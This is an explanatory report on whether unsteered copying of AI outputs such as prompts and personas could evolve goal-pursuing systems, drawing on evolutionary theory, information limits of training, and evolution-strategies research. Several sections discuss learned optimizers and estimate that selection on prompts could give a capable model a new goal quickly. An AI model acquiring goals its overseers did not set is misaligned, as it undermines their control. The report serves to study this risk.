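# Could undirected selection among AI outputs produce capable optimizers?

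## What the question asks and how to measure selection

Selection among AI outputs happens whenever people keep some of what an AI model produces and discard the rest. These models are mostly large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that write by continuing the text they are given. A few such models serve a very large number of people. For example, someone saves a prompt (the instruction they typed) because it worked well and pastes it into a group chat, where a friend adds a line. A stranger copies a whole agent set-up, meaning the standing instructions and tools a model uses to carry out tasks on its own. Most outputs disappear within minutes, but a few reach thousands of people and change as they spread, often because a model edits them. Personas, which are stable characters that a model plays once a certain text or conversation prompts it to, spread in the same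 way.

Nobody steered natural selection, and over a few billion years it produced animals that hunt, hide and plan. Nobody steers the copying and dropping of AI outputs as a whole either. Could that process also produce systems that pursue goals competently, and how many rounds of copying would it take? The question is hard to pin down, partly because "undirected" covers two different things and partly because writers on AI use "optimizer" in more than one sense.

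### The conditions for selection

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) contains one of the most quoted statements of natural selection. It gives three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential copying), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). For texts, differential copying means that people copy some more than others. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and pointed out that a population would evolve whether the resemblance came from genes or culture, so prompts can in principle meet these conditions.

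Selection doesn't require competition. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and if one divides faster, its share of the population rises. In the same way, a prompt that people typically pass on within a day will come to outnumber one that they pass on within a month, even if no one ever compares the two.

Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that heredity requires only that parent and offspring resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations do. Copying fidelity, or how much of a variant survives a copy, therefore has no universal threshold. A user who retells a persona from memory copies it badly, but a population of such retellings can still evolve if each one stays closer to its source than to the average persona.

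Godfrey-Smith also discusses culling, where some individuals die and none reproduce. The mix of types changes, but he is inclined to deny that this alone is evolution by natural selection. Someone who asks a model for four cover letters, sends the best and deletes the others has only culled, because nothing descends from the winner. Much everyday selection among AI outputs probably stops there, so a measure of evolutionary selection should count generations rather than every choice among outputs. A generation is one full round of copying, variation and selection.

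Whether a given population of AI systems meets the conditions must be tested. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats successive models as evolving lineages, but its evolutionary results depend on explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a population designed to meet the conditions. Its twenty agents ran the same model, differed only in their standing instructions, and answered arithmetic problems for money. Altered copies of the profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt.

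### Two meanings of "undirected"

Selection is undirected when people copy some variants more than others, but nobody chooses among them with the final result in view. For example, a prompt for summarizing contracts might improve this way as it passes among a few hundred lawyers, each of whom has a reason for keeping one version and dropping another. In directed selection, a person or a program scores the variants against a stated objective and keeps the best. The lawyers' selection still counts as undirected even though they have reasons for their choices. Godfrey-Smith attaches no importance to the division between natural and artificial selection, and notes that preference and choice play a causal part in many cases that biologists call natural.

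Variation is blind if it arises without regard to what works, like a typing error or a mutation in DNA, and guided if the process that produces it favors changes that are likely to work. The mutation operator is whatever produces the changed copies. For AI outputs, it is very often a language model asked to rewrite a text. The model was trained on many instructions, so its rewrites tend towards wordings that work.

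| | Blind variation | Guided variation |
|---|---|---|
| **Undirected selection** | Bacteria in a flask | Users passing on prompts that a model has rewritten |
| **Directed selection** | A program that edits code at random and keeps the versions that pass more tests | A program that has a model rewrite a prompt and keeps the top scorer |

Arguments about whether AI developers resemble breeders or an ecosystem concern the rows of this table. The columns get less attention, though they may affect the speed more. Most intuitions about what unsteered selection can do, and how slowly, come from the bacteria's cell, while AI outputs in circulation mostly belong in the cell to its right. Godfrey-Smith accepts that evolution by natural selection can act on variation already biased in a useful direction, but adds that selection may then explain less of the result. If a model wrote every variant, the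 model's training could explain much of the result.

Real cases can fall between categories. In the simulated market, the experimenters fixed the payment rule, which works much like a stated objective, but they didn't tell the agents or the rewriting model what it was. Pilgrim and colleagues concede that the design is similar to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds solutions according to their scores.

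### What counts as an optimizer

In this report, an optimizer is a system that reaches the same outcome by different means when conditions change. A behavioural test is to block the system's usual route and see whether it reaches the outcome by another.

Flint (2020), *The ground of optimization*, gives a similar definition. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One example is a short program that computes the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If the guess is overwritten while the program is running, the next steps correct it, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A ball in a valley also counts, but weakly, because it rolls back when pushed but can't get past a barrier. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom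 would lift it over the barrier. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. Requiring a system to reach its target by different means is stricter, and puts the threshold somewhere between the ball and the robot.

Some traits fit their circumstances very well but fall below that bar because they have no flexibility. The peppered moth has both fixed and flexible traits. Genes fix the adult's wing pattern, so a dark moth on pale bark stays dark, but the caterpillar slowly changes colour to match the twigs around it. For *Adaptive colour change and background choice behaviour in peppered moth caterpillars* (2019), Eacock, Rowland and colleagues reared 321 caterpillars among painted wooden rods and covered the eyes of some with black paint. The blindfolded caterpillars changed colour as much as the others did, apparently because they sense light through their skin. Given a choice between green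 and brown rods, 70 to 80 per cent of the caterpillars settled on the one that matched their own colour. The caterpillar can therefore hide from birds by changing colour or by moving to a matching background, depending on where it is. Selection produced both the wing pattern and the caterpillar's flexibility, but only the caterpillar passes the test, and only over a narrow range of conditions.

Like the wing, a catchy prompt doesn't adapt if conditions change, so it stops working if next year's model responds to the same words differently. But a prompt does nothing without a model, and the two together can be very flexible. The test should therefore be applied to the combination.

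The definition that AI safety researchers have used most is older and depends on what happens inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Outward behavior alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. On this view, plants only follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, while humans also search.

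The two definitions usually agree, but a system can meet either one without meeting the other. A tree regrows from a stump and the caterpillar adjusts to its twigs, so both reach their outcome under changed conditions, though nothing suggests that either compares plans against a stored objective. A route planner that searches a stored map for the shortest path is an optimizer by the internal definition, but if a bridge closes and the map doesn't show it, the planner fails to get drivers to their destinations because it keeps sending them to the closed bridge.

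Behaviour is the more usable standard when the cases range from bacteria to chat personas, because in most of them nobody can look inside and find an explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. But different goals can produce the same behaviour in a test. In one of their examples, an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and testing it in more mazes with red doors won't show which. The tester needs a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. A test for an optimizer has to vary the conditions that separate one candidate goal from another, since results under familiar conditions are weak evidence of behaviour under other conditions.

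### What selection could produce

Selection among AI outputs could produce a new ability, a goal for an already capable model, or text that spreads without having a goal. People tend to discuss these three outcomes as if they were the same.

An ability is new if the system has it after selection and earlier versions could not show it under any instructions. Researchers can test this by giving the model from before selection plain instructions and many attempts. If it ever succeeds, the ability already existed, and selection only exposed it or made it more reliable.

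When selection gives a system a new goal, the system already has the competence it needs, and the selected text changes what the system uses it for. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change can move its target while leaving it as robust as before. For example, changing a few memory registers in a robot that carries a vase to one spot will make it carry the vase somewhere else just as reliably. No comparably small change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place, and retargeting a tree would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. A language model with a prompt looks like an extreme case, since one paragraph of text can turn it from a tutor into a negotiator. Selection that works only on paragraphs could therefore change a model's goals without adding any competence.

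Another product is text that spreads because it is good at spreading. Lewontin recounts experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA molecules in a tube with an enzyme that copies them. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. The mutant had adapted without pursuing anything. Some AI text surely spreads in the same way, because people share what they find funny or eerie. High copy numbers look much the same for all three products, so popularity is poor evidence of a goal.

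### Bits of selection

How long selection would take depends on how much information it can add per round, which information theory limits. If a fraction f of the variants survives, each round adds at most log₂(1/f) bits. This limit is one bit when half the variants survive and log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, when one in twenty survives.

The average effect of picking the best of N is smaller. Rank each possible output by the share of all outputs that it beats, a number u between 0 and 1. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The best of N independent outputs has the probability density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near the top. The standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: take the ratio between the new and the old probability of each output, take its logarithm, and average over the new distribution.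 Here that gives ln N plus (N−1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u for the winner is −1/N. The result is

ln N − (N−1)/N nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. For N = 20 the formula gives 2.996 − 0.95 = 2.05 nats, or about 2.95 bits. It falls short of 4.3 because the best of twenty drafts is not reliably in the top twentieth of what the model can write. About 36 per cent of the time, none of the twenty is.

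*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which amounts to one bit, but the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn. The error is small when outputs rarely repeat. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ nats, which is less than a thousandth of a nat for twenty samples and a δ of one in a million. The formula is therefore accurate enough for long texts but not for yes-or-no answers.

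Bits from successive rounds of selection can add up. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) measure the information in a genome by how far it diverges from what evolution without selection would have produced. Selection that fixes the letters at n positions in a DNA sequence adds 2n bits, since each position has four possible letters. They prove that the information gained over many generations cannot exceed the sum of the selection exerted in each generation.

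For AI outputs, this makes successive rounds of selection far more valuable than a larger pool to select from. If a million users each draw twenty outputs and the best of all twenty million is selected, the ceiling is log₂ 20,000,000, or about 24 bits. Six rounds of choosing one output from twenty, each starting from the last winner, have a ceiling of about 26 bits and use only 120 outputs.

All of this assumes accurate choices and faithful copies. If people mean to keep the top twentieth but half of their choices are in effect random, half the survivors come from the top twentieth and half from anywhere, and the divergence drops from 4.3 bits to 1.3. Copying errors have the same effect. If each copy has an even chance of losing the trait and reverting to whatever the mutation operator would have written anyway, the original 4.3 bits fall to 1.3 after one copy and 0.14 after three, unless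 fresh selection restores them. More is lost between a text and what it does, because two people who paste in the same prompt get different answers. Hledík and colleagues prove the biological counterpart, that the information in a trait can never exceed the information in the genes behind it and that noise between the two widens the gap.

The biggest limitation is that bits of selection are measured against what the mutation operator would have produced without selection, so they leave out whatever the operator itself contributed. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an earlier measure that also depends on a baseline. That measure takes the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, under an assumed distribution without optimization, and converts it to bits, with a smaller share giving more bits. If the baseline is random typing with 26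 letters and a space, producing one particular 100-character prompt takes about 475 bits, or at least 110 rounds of picking one output from twenty without error. The figure is somewhat lower if we count the many other prompts that would work as well. A language model writes a usable prompt on the first request, with zero bits of selection.

So an experiment needs a control that runs the mutation operator without selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' control, agents left at random, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent over 25 rounds, compared with a rise from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined wrong answers. At face value, about half of the improvement came from the rewriting model's own tendencies, but the control's rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, so it may be partly luck. Selection did contribute,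 since the market's final accuracy was significantly higher than the control's.

The same arithmetic shows why a new goal could appear much sooner than a new ability. Suppose a model can already play a thousand personas, rewriting produces each equally often, and one of them has a particular goal. Singling out that persona takes log₂ 1000, or about ten bits, which three or four good rounds of choosing from twenty outputs could supply. But selection cannot pick out an ability that no output shows even in part.

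### What to record for each case

Comparing bacteria with prompts and personas requires four facts about each case: the number of selection events, the bits available to selection, the source of the variation, and the result. In the market that fined errors, each run had about 19 replacements spread over twenty places, so no single prompt had them all in its ancestry. Each new agent's parent came from the five most profitable survivors, roughly the top quarter, which allows about two bits per replacement. Removing one bankrupt agent in twenty adds less than a tenth of a bit. The variation came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic language model, which was told to rewrite the prompt "with variation". The resulting prompts included wording such as "Double-check your calculations", which made the arithmetic more careful in a model that could already do the sums about a third of the time.

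## How much trained models learn from each sample

Each replacement in the simulated market provided about two bits of information for selection. Whether that is a lot depends on how much a model learns from each sample in ordinary training. Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Both stages normally use gradient descent, which computes how to change each of the network's weights to reduce the error.

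### One error, a correction for every weight

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit of a network influences another. If the model gives a probability of 2 per cent to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits. The training program then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculates how much a slight change in each unit's output would change the error. To get the correction for a weight, it multiplies the signal that entered through that weight by the value it calculated for the unit receiving the signal. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

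Computing a correction for every weight takes relatively little computation. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts N² multiplications and additions to run a layer with N inputs and N outputs forwards, and another 2N² for the backward pass that computes the corrections. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so one token yields about 16.8 million corrections for three times the computation of just using the layer. Without the backward pass, a program could change one weight slightly at a time and rerun the model to see if the error fell, but that would take about 16.8 million runs.

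Selection has no backward pass, so it shows that one variant did better than another but not which differences helped. If a rewritten prompt differs from its parent in ten phrases and works better, some of the ten may be useless or harmful, and people will copy them along with the rest. Finding out which phrases matter takes more trials.

The program derives all 16.8 million corrections from one observed token, so they aren't 16.8 million separate facts. How much information the token provides is a separate question from how well the method turns that information into changes.

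### Bits per token and per episode

A token to which the model gave probability q reveals −log₂ q bits. Toby Ord estimates the average in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. At the very start of training, a model can learn at most about 16 bits per token, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once it knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. For most of pretraining the figure is nearer 3, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. Thinking Machines Lab puts it at around one bit for typical training text.

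Ord checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that he estimates had about 10¹² weights and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At roughly 30 bits per weight, the model could store 3 bits per token. That capacity is generous, since earlier work cited by Thinking Machines Lab found that networks stored only about 2 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, GPT-4 could store 0.2 bits per token, which is still far more than reinforcement learning provides.

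In reinforcement learning on a pass/fail task, the model writes a complete attempt, called an episode or rollout, and learns only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the outcome carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

At p = 0.5 this is exactly one bit. At p = 0.01 it is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because a success gives 6.6 bits but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure gives almost none. At p = 0 the outcome is certain and carries no information. The previous section estimated that singling out one persona in a thousand takes about ten bits. That would require at least ten episodes at p = 0.5, or about 124 at p = 0.01. The limit is the same whether a program checks the answers or a user gives a thumbs-up.

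Reinforcement learning still uses gradients. The backward pass finds the change to each weight that would make the whole attempt more likely, and the reward determines whether to apply or reverse that change, and how strongly. Thinking Machines Lab bases a proof on this split. The change found by the backward pass depends only on the text the model wrote, so all the information an update contains about the reward comes through one number. If that number can take B values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is. The proof covers policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models. A model could learn more from each episode if it were also trained to predict what it observes along the way.

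The totals are small. One of the lab's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the model could learn at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 5.3 million episodes. At one bit each, that is about 660 kilobytes, the size of a modest photograph. To test the argument, the lab trained only a small add-on, with about 3 million weights, to a model with 8 billion weights. This worked as well as training the full model, as expected if the reward carried so little information.

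Longer episodes yield less information per token. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens and concludes that reinforcement learning then offers on the order of a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining. He cautions that these figures are ceilings, that partial credit could raise them, and that much of the text on the internet isn't worth learning.

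That last caveat is the main point of a reply, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning on language models often brings strong gains within ten update steps, which pretraining almost never does. The post argues that most of the bits in pretraining concern exact wording that has nothing to do with success at the task, whereas the few bits of reward are all about success. Its best evidence is that training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it supplies far more bits from much the same text. The post is openly speculative and reports no measurements, but this comparison counts against treating bits per sample as a measure of progress.

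The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Ord thinks reinforcement learning gives models depth in the tasks it targets but reduces their breadth. The reply accepts that the bits are scarce and that the method only works when the model is already close to the goal, so it could not, for example, teach a model language from scratch. Direct evidence on how the gains grow with scale is weaker. In another essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gains from 100 times more computing at the time of use takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data behind this estimate are thin.

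### Selection applied directly to weights

Evolution strategies train a network without a backward pass, so they show what selection can do with the same material. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version. They made N copies of a model and added random noise to every weight of each copy. They scored the copies on a set of problems and converted each score to Z, its distance from the average in standard deviations. Then they moved the original weights θ by the average of the noise vectors ε, each multiplied by its copy's Z:

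θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where α sets the size of the step. Copies that did better than average pull the weights towards their own noise, and worse ones push them away. This is directed selection on blind variation, except that every copy contributes to the next generation in proportion to its score, including the bad ones.

The table compares the amounts of information, with the best-of-twenty choice from the previous section for reference.

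| Method | One sample | Most it can reveal | Source of the direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | One token | About 16 bits at first, 1 to 3 later | Backward pass |
| Pass/fail reinforcement learning | One episode, often thousands of tokens | H(p), at most 1 bit | Backward pass; the reward sets sign and strength |
| Evolution strategies | One noisy copy with a mark out of 800 | 9.6 bits, after 800 answers | Random noise |
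| Keeping one text in twenty | Twenty texts and a choice | 4.3 bits | The mutation operator |

Random noise is a very poor way to find a useful direction in a large network. The network's weights can be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions, one per weight, where one direction improves the score fastest. A random noise vector has a length of about √d but typically extends only about one unit along that direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so the noise is typically within roughly a thousandth of a degree of a right angle to the useful direction. Averaging over N copies only reduces the useless part of the step to √(d/N) times the useful part. Making the two equal would take as many copies as there are weights, or 7 billion trials for a single step. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the resources needed grew with the square of the number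 of weights.

Researchers therefore assumed that the method could not work on large models. Qiu and colleagues report that earlier studies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,440 as the largest population in the best known of those studies. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30 copies on models with up to 8 billion weights.

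Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points. PPO and GRPO, the two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, raised it by 17.9 and about 21 points with the same number of evaluations. Evolution strategies usually matched the reinforcement learning result with less than a fifth of the evaluations. They raised the accuracy of the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while neither of the other methods got it above 0.5 per cent. The comparison covered only one kind of puzzle, though it favoured reinforcement learning in one respect, because the researchers tuned its settings for each model and used a single setting for evolution strategies throughout.

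Later work is less lopsided. Sarkar and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed to generate the noise by building each layer's noise from two thin matrices, a method they call EGGROLL. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, it reached 35 per cent on Countdown against 23 for GRPO, with the same hardware and time. However, it ran 1,024 attempts in parallel where GRPO had memory for only 64, so if each update used one such batch, it made about eleven times as many attempts in total. Its advantage was therefore in speed, not in learning per sample. On Qwen models, the family that Qiu and colleagues mostly used, it only roughly equalled GRPO. It did scale further, improving a 14-billion-weight model from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 one, after 12 hours on 32 processors. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi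 (2026) then cut the evaluations per noise vector from two to one and did better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings given equal time.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

Most of the movement in each step is useless. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, a step moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in the useful one. This raises the question of why the irrelevant movement does so little harm.

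In the researchers' model, irrelevant movement reduces the expected gain from a step only where the score curves downwards. The expected gain is a useful term, which doesn't depend on the number of copies N, minus a penalty of (α²/2N) tr(Q). Q describes how sharply the score falls away around the current weights, and tr(Q) adds this up over all directions. If the score is flat in nearly all of the 7 billion directions, the sum stays small, so a few dozen copies are enough to make the penalty negligible and extra copies add almost nothing. When the researchers measured single steps on a Sudoku task, the gain levelled off at around 30 copies.

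The researchers also found that, for most of the training run, all 30 copies scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. Noise of that size damages any copy, but it damages some less than others, and the differences still point to useful directions. Replacing the model with its best copy would have made it worse at every such step. They also tried moving the model toward only the best of the 30 copies, by the size of a normal step. This improved the model, but clearly less than the weighted average did. People who pass on the prompt they like best are doing something closer to this weaker method, since nobody collects the failures and subtracts them.

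Other studies also find that few directions matter in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that adjusting a small number of combined parameters could work as well as adjusting all the weights. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that a small set of sharply curved directions accounts for most of the improvement. They also report that with fixed settings the score often rises and then declines. According to *Hyper-ES* (2026), irrelevant movement builds up over many steps and can make training unstable, so the drift does little harm but probably some.

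### Does it take a pretrained start?

If pretraining makes the search easy, even a method with no successive steps should work near pretrained weights and fail elsewhere. Gan and Isola tested this with random guessing in *Neural Thickets* (2026). They created up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on training problems, and had those 50 vote on answers to new problems. Keeping 50 of 5,000 is at most 6.6 bits of selection, in a single round. With equal training compute, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to 8 billion weights. Voting accounted for much of this performance, and the other methods also improved when they used it.

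The same procedure on networks without pretraining stayed near zero at every size. Among pretrained models, it did nothing for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which has about 0.1 billion weights. It helped only a little at half a billion weights, and the gains rose steeply from about 1.5 billion. In a much smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then looked for noisy copies that could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, the noise hardly changed the predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, some copies did well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, there was nothing left to improve. Broad pretraining that already covers the kind of behaviour wanted seems to be what helps.

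On a set of school mathematics problems, Gan and Isola traced 19.0 points of the improvement to answers that the original model had already got right but put in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points to problems it had got wrong. Even the 12.3 points don't show a new ability in the sense used here, because the original model might have solved those problems given more attempts. The copies were also specialized, and noise that helped with one task tended to hurt others.

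Two results complicate this picture, because selection trained both networks from random weights. Dailey and colleagues used only 16 copies per step to train a network of 60,000 weights to read handwritten digits, so a small population doesn't strictly need a pretrained start. But the network was tiny, and on a task with ten possible answers even random weights get some right, so scores differ from the first step. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 noisy copies per step, its error fell to 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a model of similar dimensions trained by basic gradient descent on equal batches of data. Selection took around 180 times as many processor-hours, and a population of two did far worse. The two models also had different designs, so the small difference in error is weak evidence about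 which training method is better. Both models predict text poorly by current standards. Thinking Machines Lab puts typical loss at about one bit per token, and a token usually spans several bytes.

Selection can build an ability from nothing if the score registers small improvements from the start. Scores for character prediction do this, because any shift of probability towards the right letter counts. If a hard task is scored pass/fail, every untrained variant fails until the population is so large that one succeeds by luck. Even with a graded score, the Sarkar experiment needed a million variants per step to train a very weak model.

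Thirty copies or one round of guessing may be enough to improve a capable model, but it's unclear how much improvement this can produce. Gan and Isola saw their gains flatten as they added guesses, even when plotted against the logarithm of the number of guesses. They suggest that further gains may require moving farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare for blind guessing to find.

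## Natural selection in living and digital organisms

Biological evolution is the clear case of undirected selection producing capable optimizers. Variation was blind and nobody judged the results, yet evolution produced caterpillars that match the twigs they live on and people who plan years ahead. It also took hundreds of millions of years. If selection is always that slow, AI outputs have little chance of doing the same, but some of the slowness may come from the conditions under which life evolved.

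### How fast selection can add information

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genome would arise by chance. Suppose a share p of a population carries a helpful variant of a gene. Without selection, the chance that the variant eventually takes over the population is p, so selection that makes the takeover certain adds log₂(1/p) bits. For the variant to take over, individuals without it have to die early or leave fewer offspring. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had calculated that in the simplest case these deaths add up to ln(1/p) times the size of the population. If the variant starts in one individual in a thousand, selection adds about 10 bits and requires deaths equal to about 6.9 times the population size, spread over many generations.

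The ratio is 1.44 bits per population's worth of deaths for any p, so the rate depends only on how many deaths a species can sustain. Kimura put that at about a fifth of the population per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. At about one generation a year, this adds up to roughly 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, when most of the main animal groups appeared. That is 12.5 megabytes, only about 19 times the ceiling that the previous section gave for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

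Worden's *A speed limit for evolution* (1995) derived a stricter limit for single traits. The information expressed in one part of an organism, such as its brain, typically grows by no more than a small fraction of a bit per generation, because only some of the selection on a species acts on that part. A tenth of a bit per generation would allow 25,000 bits, or about three kilobytes, over the roughly 250,000 generations since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

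In a textbook chapter called *Why have sex?* (2003), the physicist David MacKay calculated much higher rates for species that mix their genes. In his model, a genome has G sites that are each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. If each offspring is a copy of a single parent with a few mutations, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, as one would expect from keeping half. The gain rises to the order of √G bits per generation if offspring mix the genomes of two parents (recombination).

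For example, if a genome has 10,000 sites and half of them are right by chance, the number of right sites varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half of the population is on average 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 sites, above the mean. Without recombination, selection soon uses up these differences, and only new mutations can supply more. With recombination, children combine right sites from both parents, so the next generation spreads out again around a higher average. This is why getting all 10,000 sites right would take a few hundred generations with recombination and about ten thousand without it.

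The model assumes that every site helps regardless of the others, which is rarely true of real genes. Hledík and colleagues point out that recombination can be a disadvantage when adaptation depends on particular combinations, since it breaks them up. But they also proved a general limit: the information that a population gains in a generation can't exceed the number of parents drawn multiplied by the variation in fitness, measured in bits. For a population of N, this is N times higher than the early limits of Kimura and Worden, which shows why those were too strict.

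The higher rate is possible only when selection on each site is weak. Strong selection on a single site mostly makes a variant spread faster, and does much less to change whether it takes over the population. Weak selection on many sites at once can accumulate the same information with far less selection. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 sites each, and selection shifted the odds at each site so slightly that it held only 0.088 bits. Together the sites held 88 bits, which required 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. By the same formula, a human-like population of 10,000 could accumulate 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier gains.

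The limit of log₂(1/f) bits per round from the first section therefore applies to a single lineage. A population of prompts could gain more in total if users often combined the best lines from several prompts and those lines helped independently of each other.

### How much a lineage can keep

Copying errors set a separate limit, which the chemist Manfred Eigen derived in 1971. Suppose L sites in a genome matter and each has a probability μ of being miscopied. A copy is perfect with probability (1−μ)^L, which is close to e^(−μL). If the best genome leaves σ times as many offspring as its damaged relatives, its perfect copies only hold their share of the population when

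σ e^(−μL) > 1, or L < ln σ / μ.

ln σ is usually a small number because a logarithm grows slowly, so the limit is about 1/μ sites. Biologists call this limit the error threshold. In a longer genome, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, however long the process runs.

Recombination loosens this limit as well. According to Hledík and colleagues, an asexual population of N individuals can maintain at most on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, even with unlimited selection. With recombination and weak selection on many sites, a population can maintain up to about N/μ bits for each bit of selection per generation, as long as mutations are rare.

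The threshold limits some AI outputs much more than others. Copying and pasting a prompt makes almost no errors, so the threshold hardly restricts its length. Someone who retells a persona from memory might get one detail in ten wrong. Even if people kept only the best of every twenty retellings, so that σ is 20 and ln σ is about 3, selection could preserve only about 30 of the persona's details, and the rest would drift.

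### A new food source after 31,000 generations

The longest-running evolution experiment shows how long a new ability can take to evolve under undirected selection. The biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and laboratory staff have moved a sample of each to fresh medium every day since, without scoring the bacteria. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review of such work, dates the start to 1987 and counts more than 68,000 generations.

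Their medium contains glucose, which they eat, and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* can't normally use as food when oxygen is present. In one population, a lineage that could live on citrate appeared after 31,000 generations, about 15 years into the experiment (Leiby, Harcombe and Marx, 2012, *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*). Its descendants came to dominate the population and then diversified (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability. Across all twelve populations up to generation 68,000, it appeared once in about 780,000 generations of evolving without it.

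Citrate had been available every day, and any cell that could use it would have benefited greatly. The long delay suggests that the limiting factor was the supply of variants. Leon and colleagues describe the reason for the delay as unclear, and look for it in earlier genetic and ecological events that helped the ability evolve. The new ability also drew on existing parts. *E. coli* already has a gene for importing citrate that is normally active only without oxygen, and the key mutation put a copy of it next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

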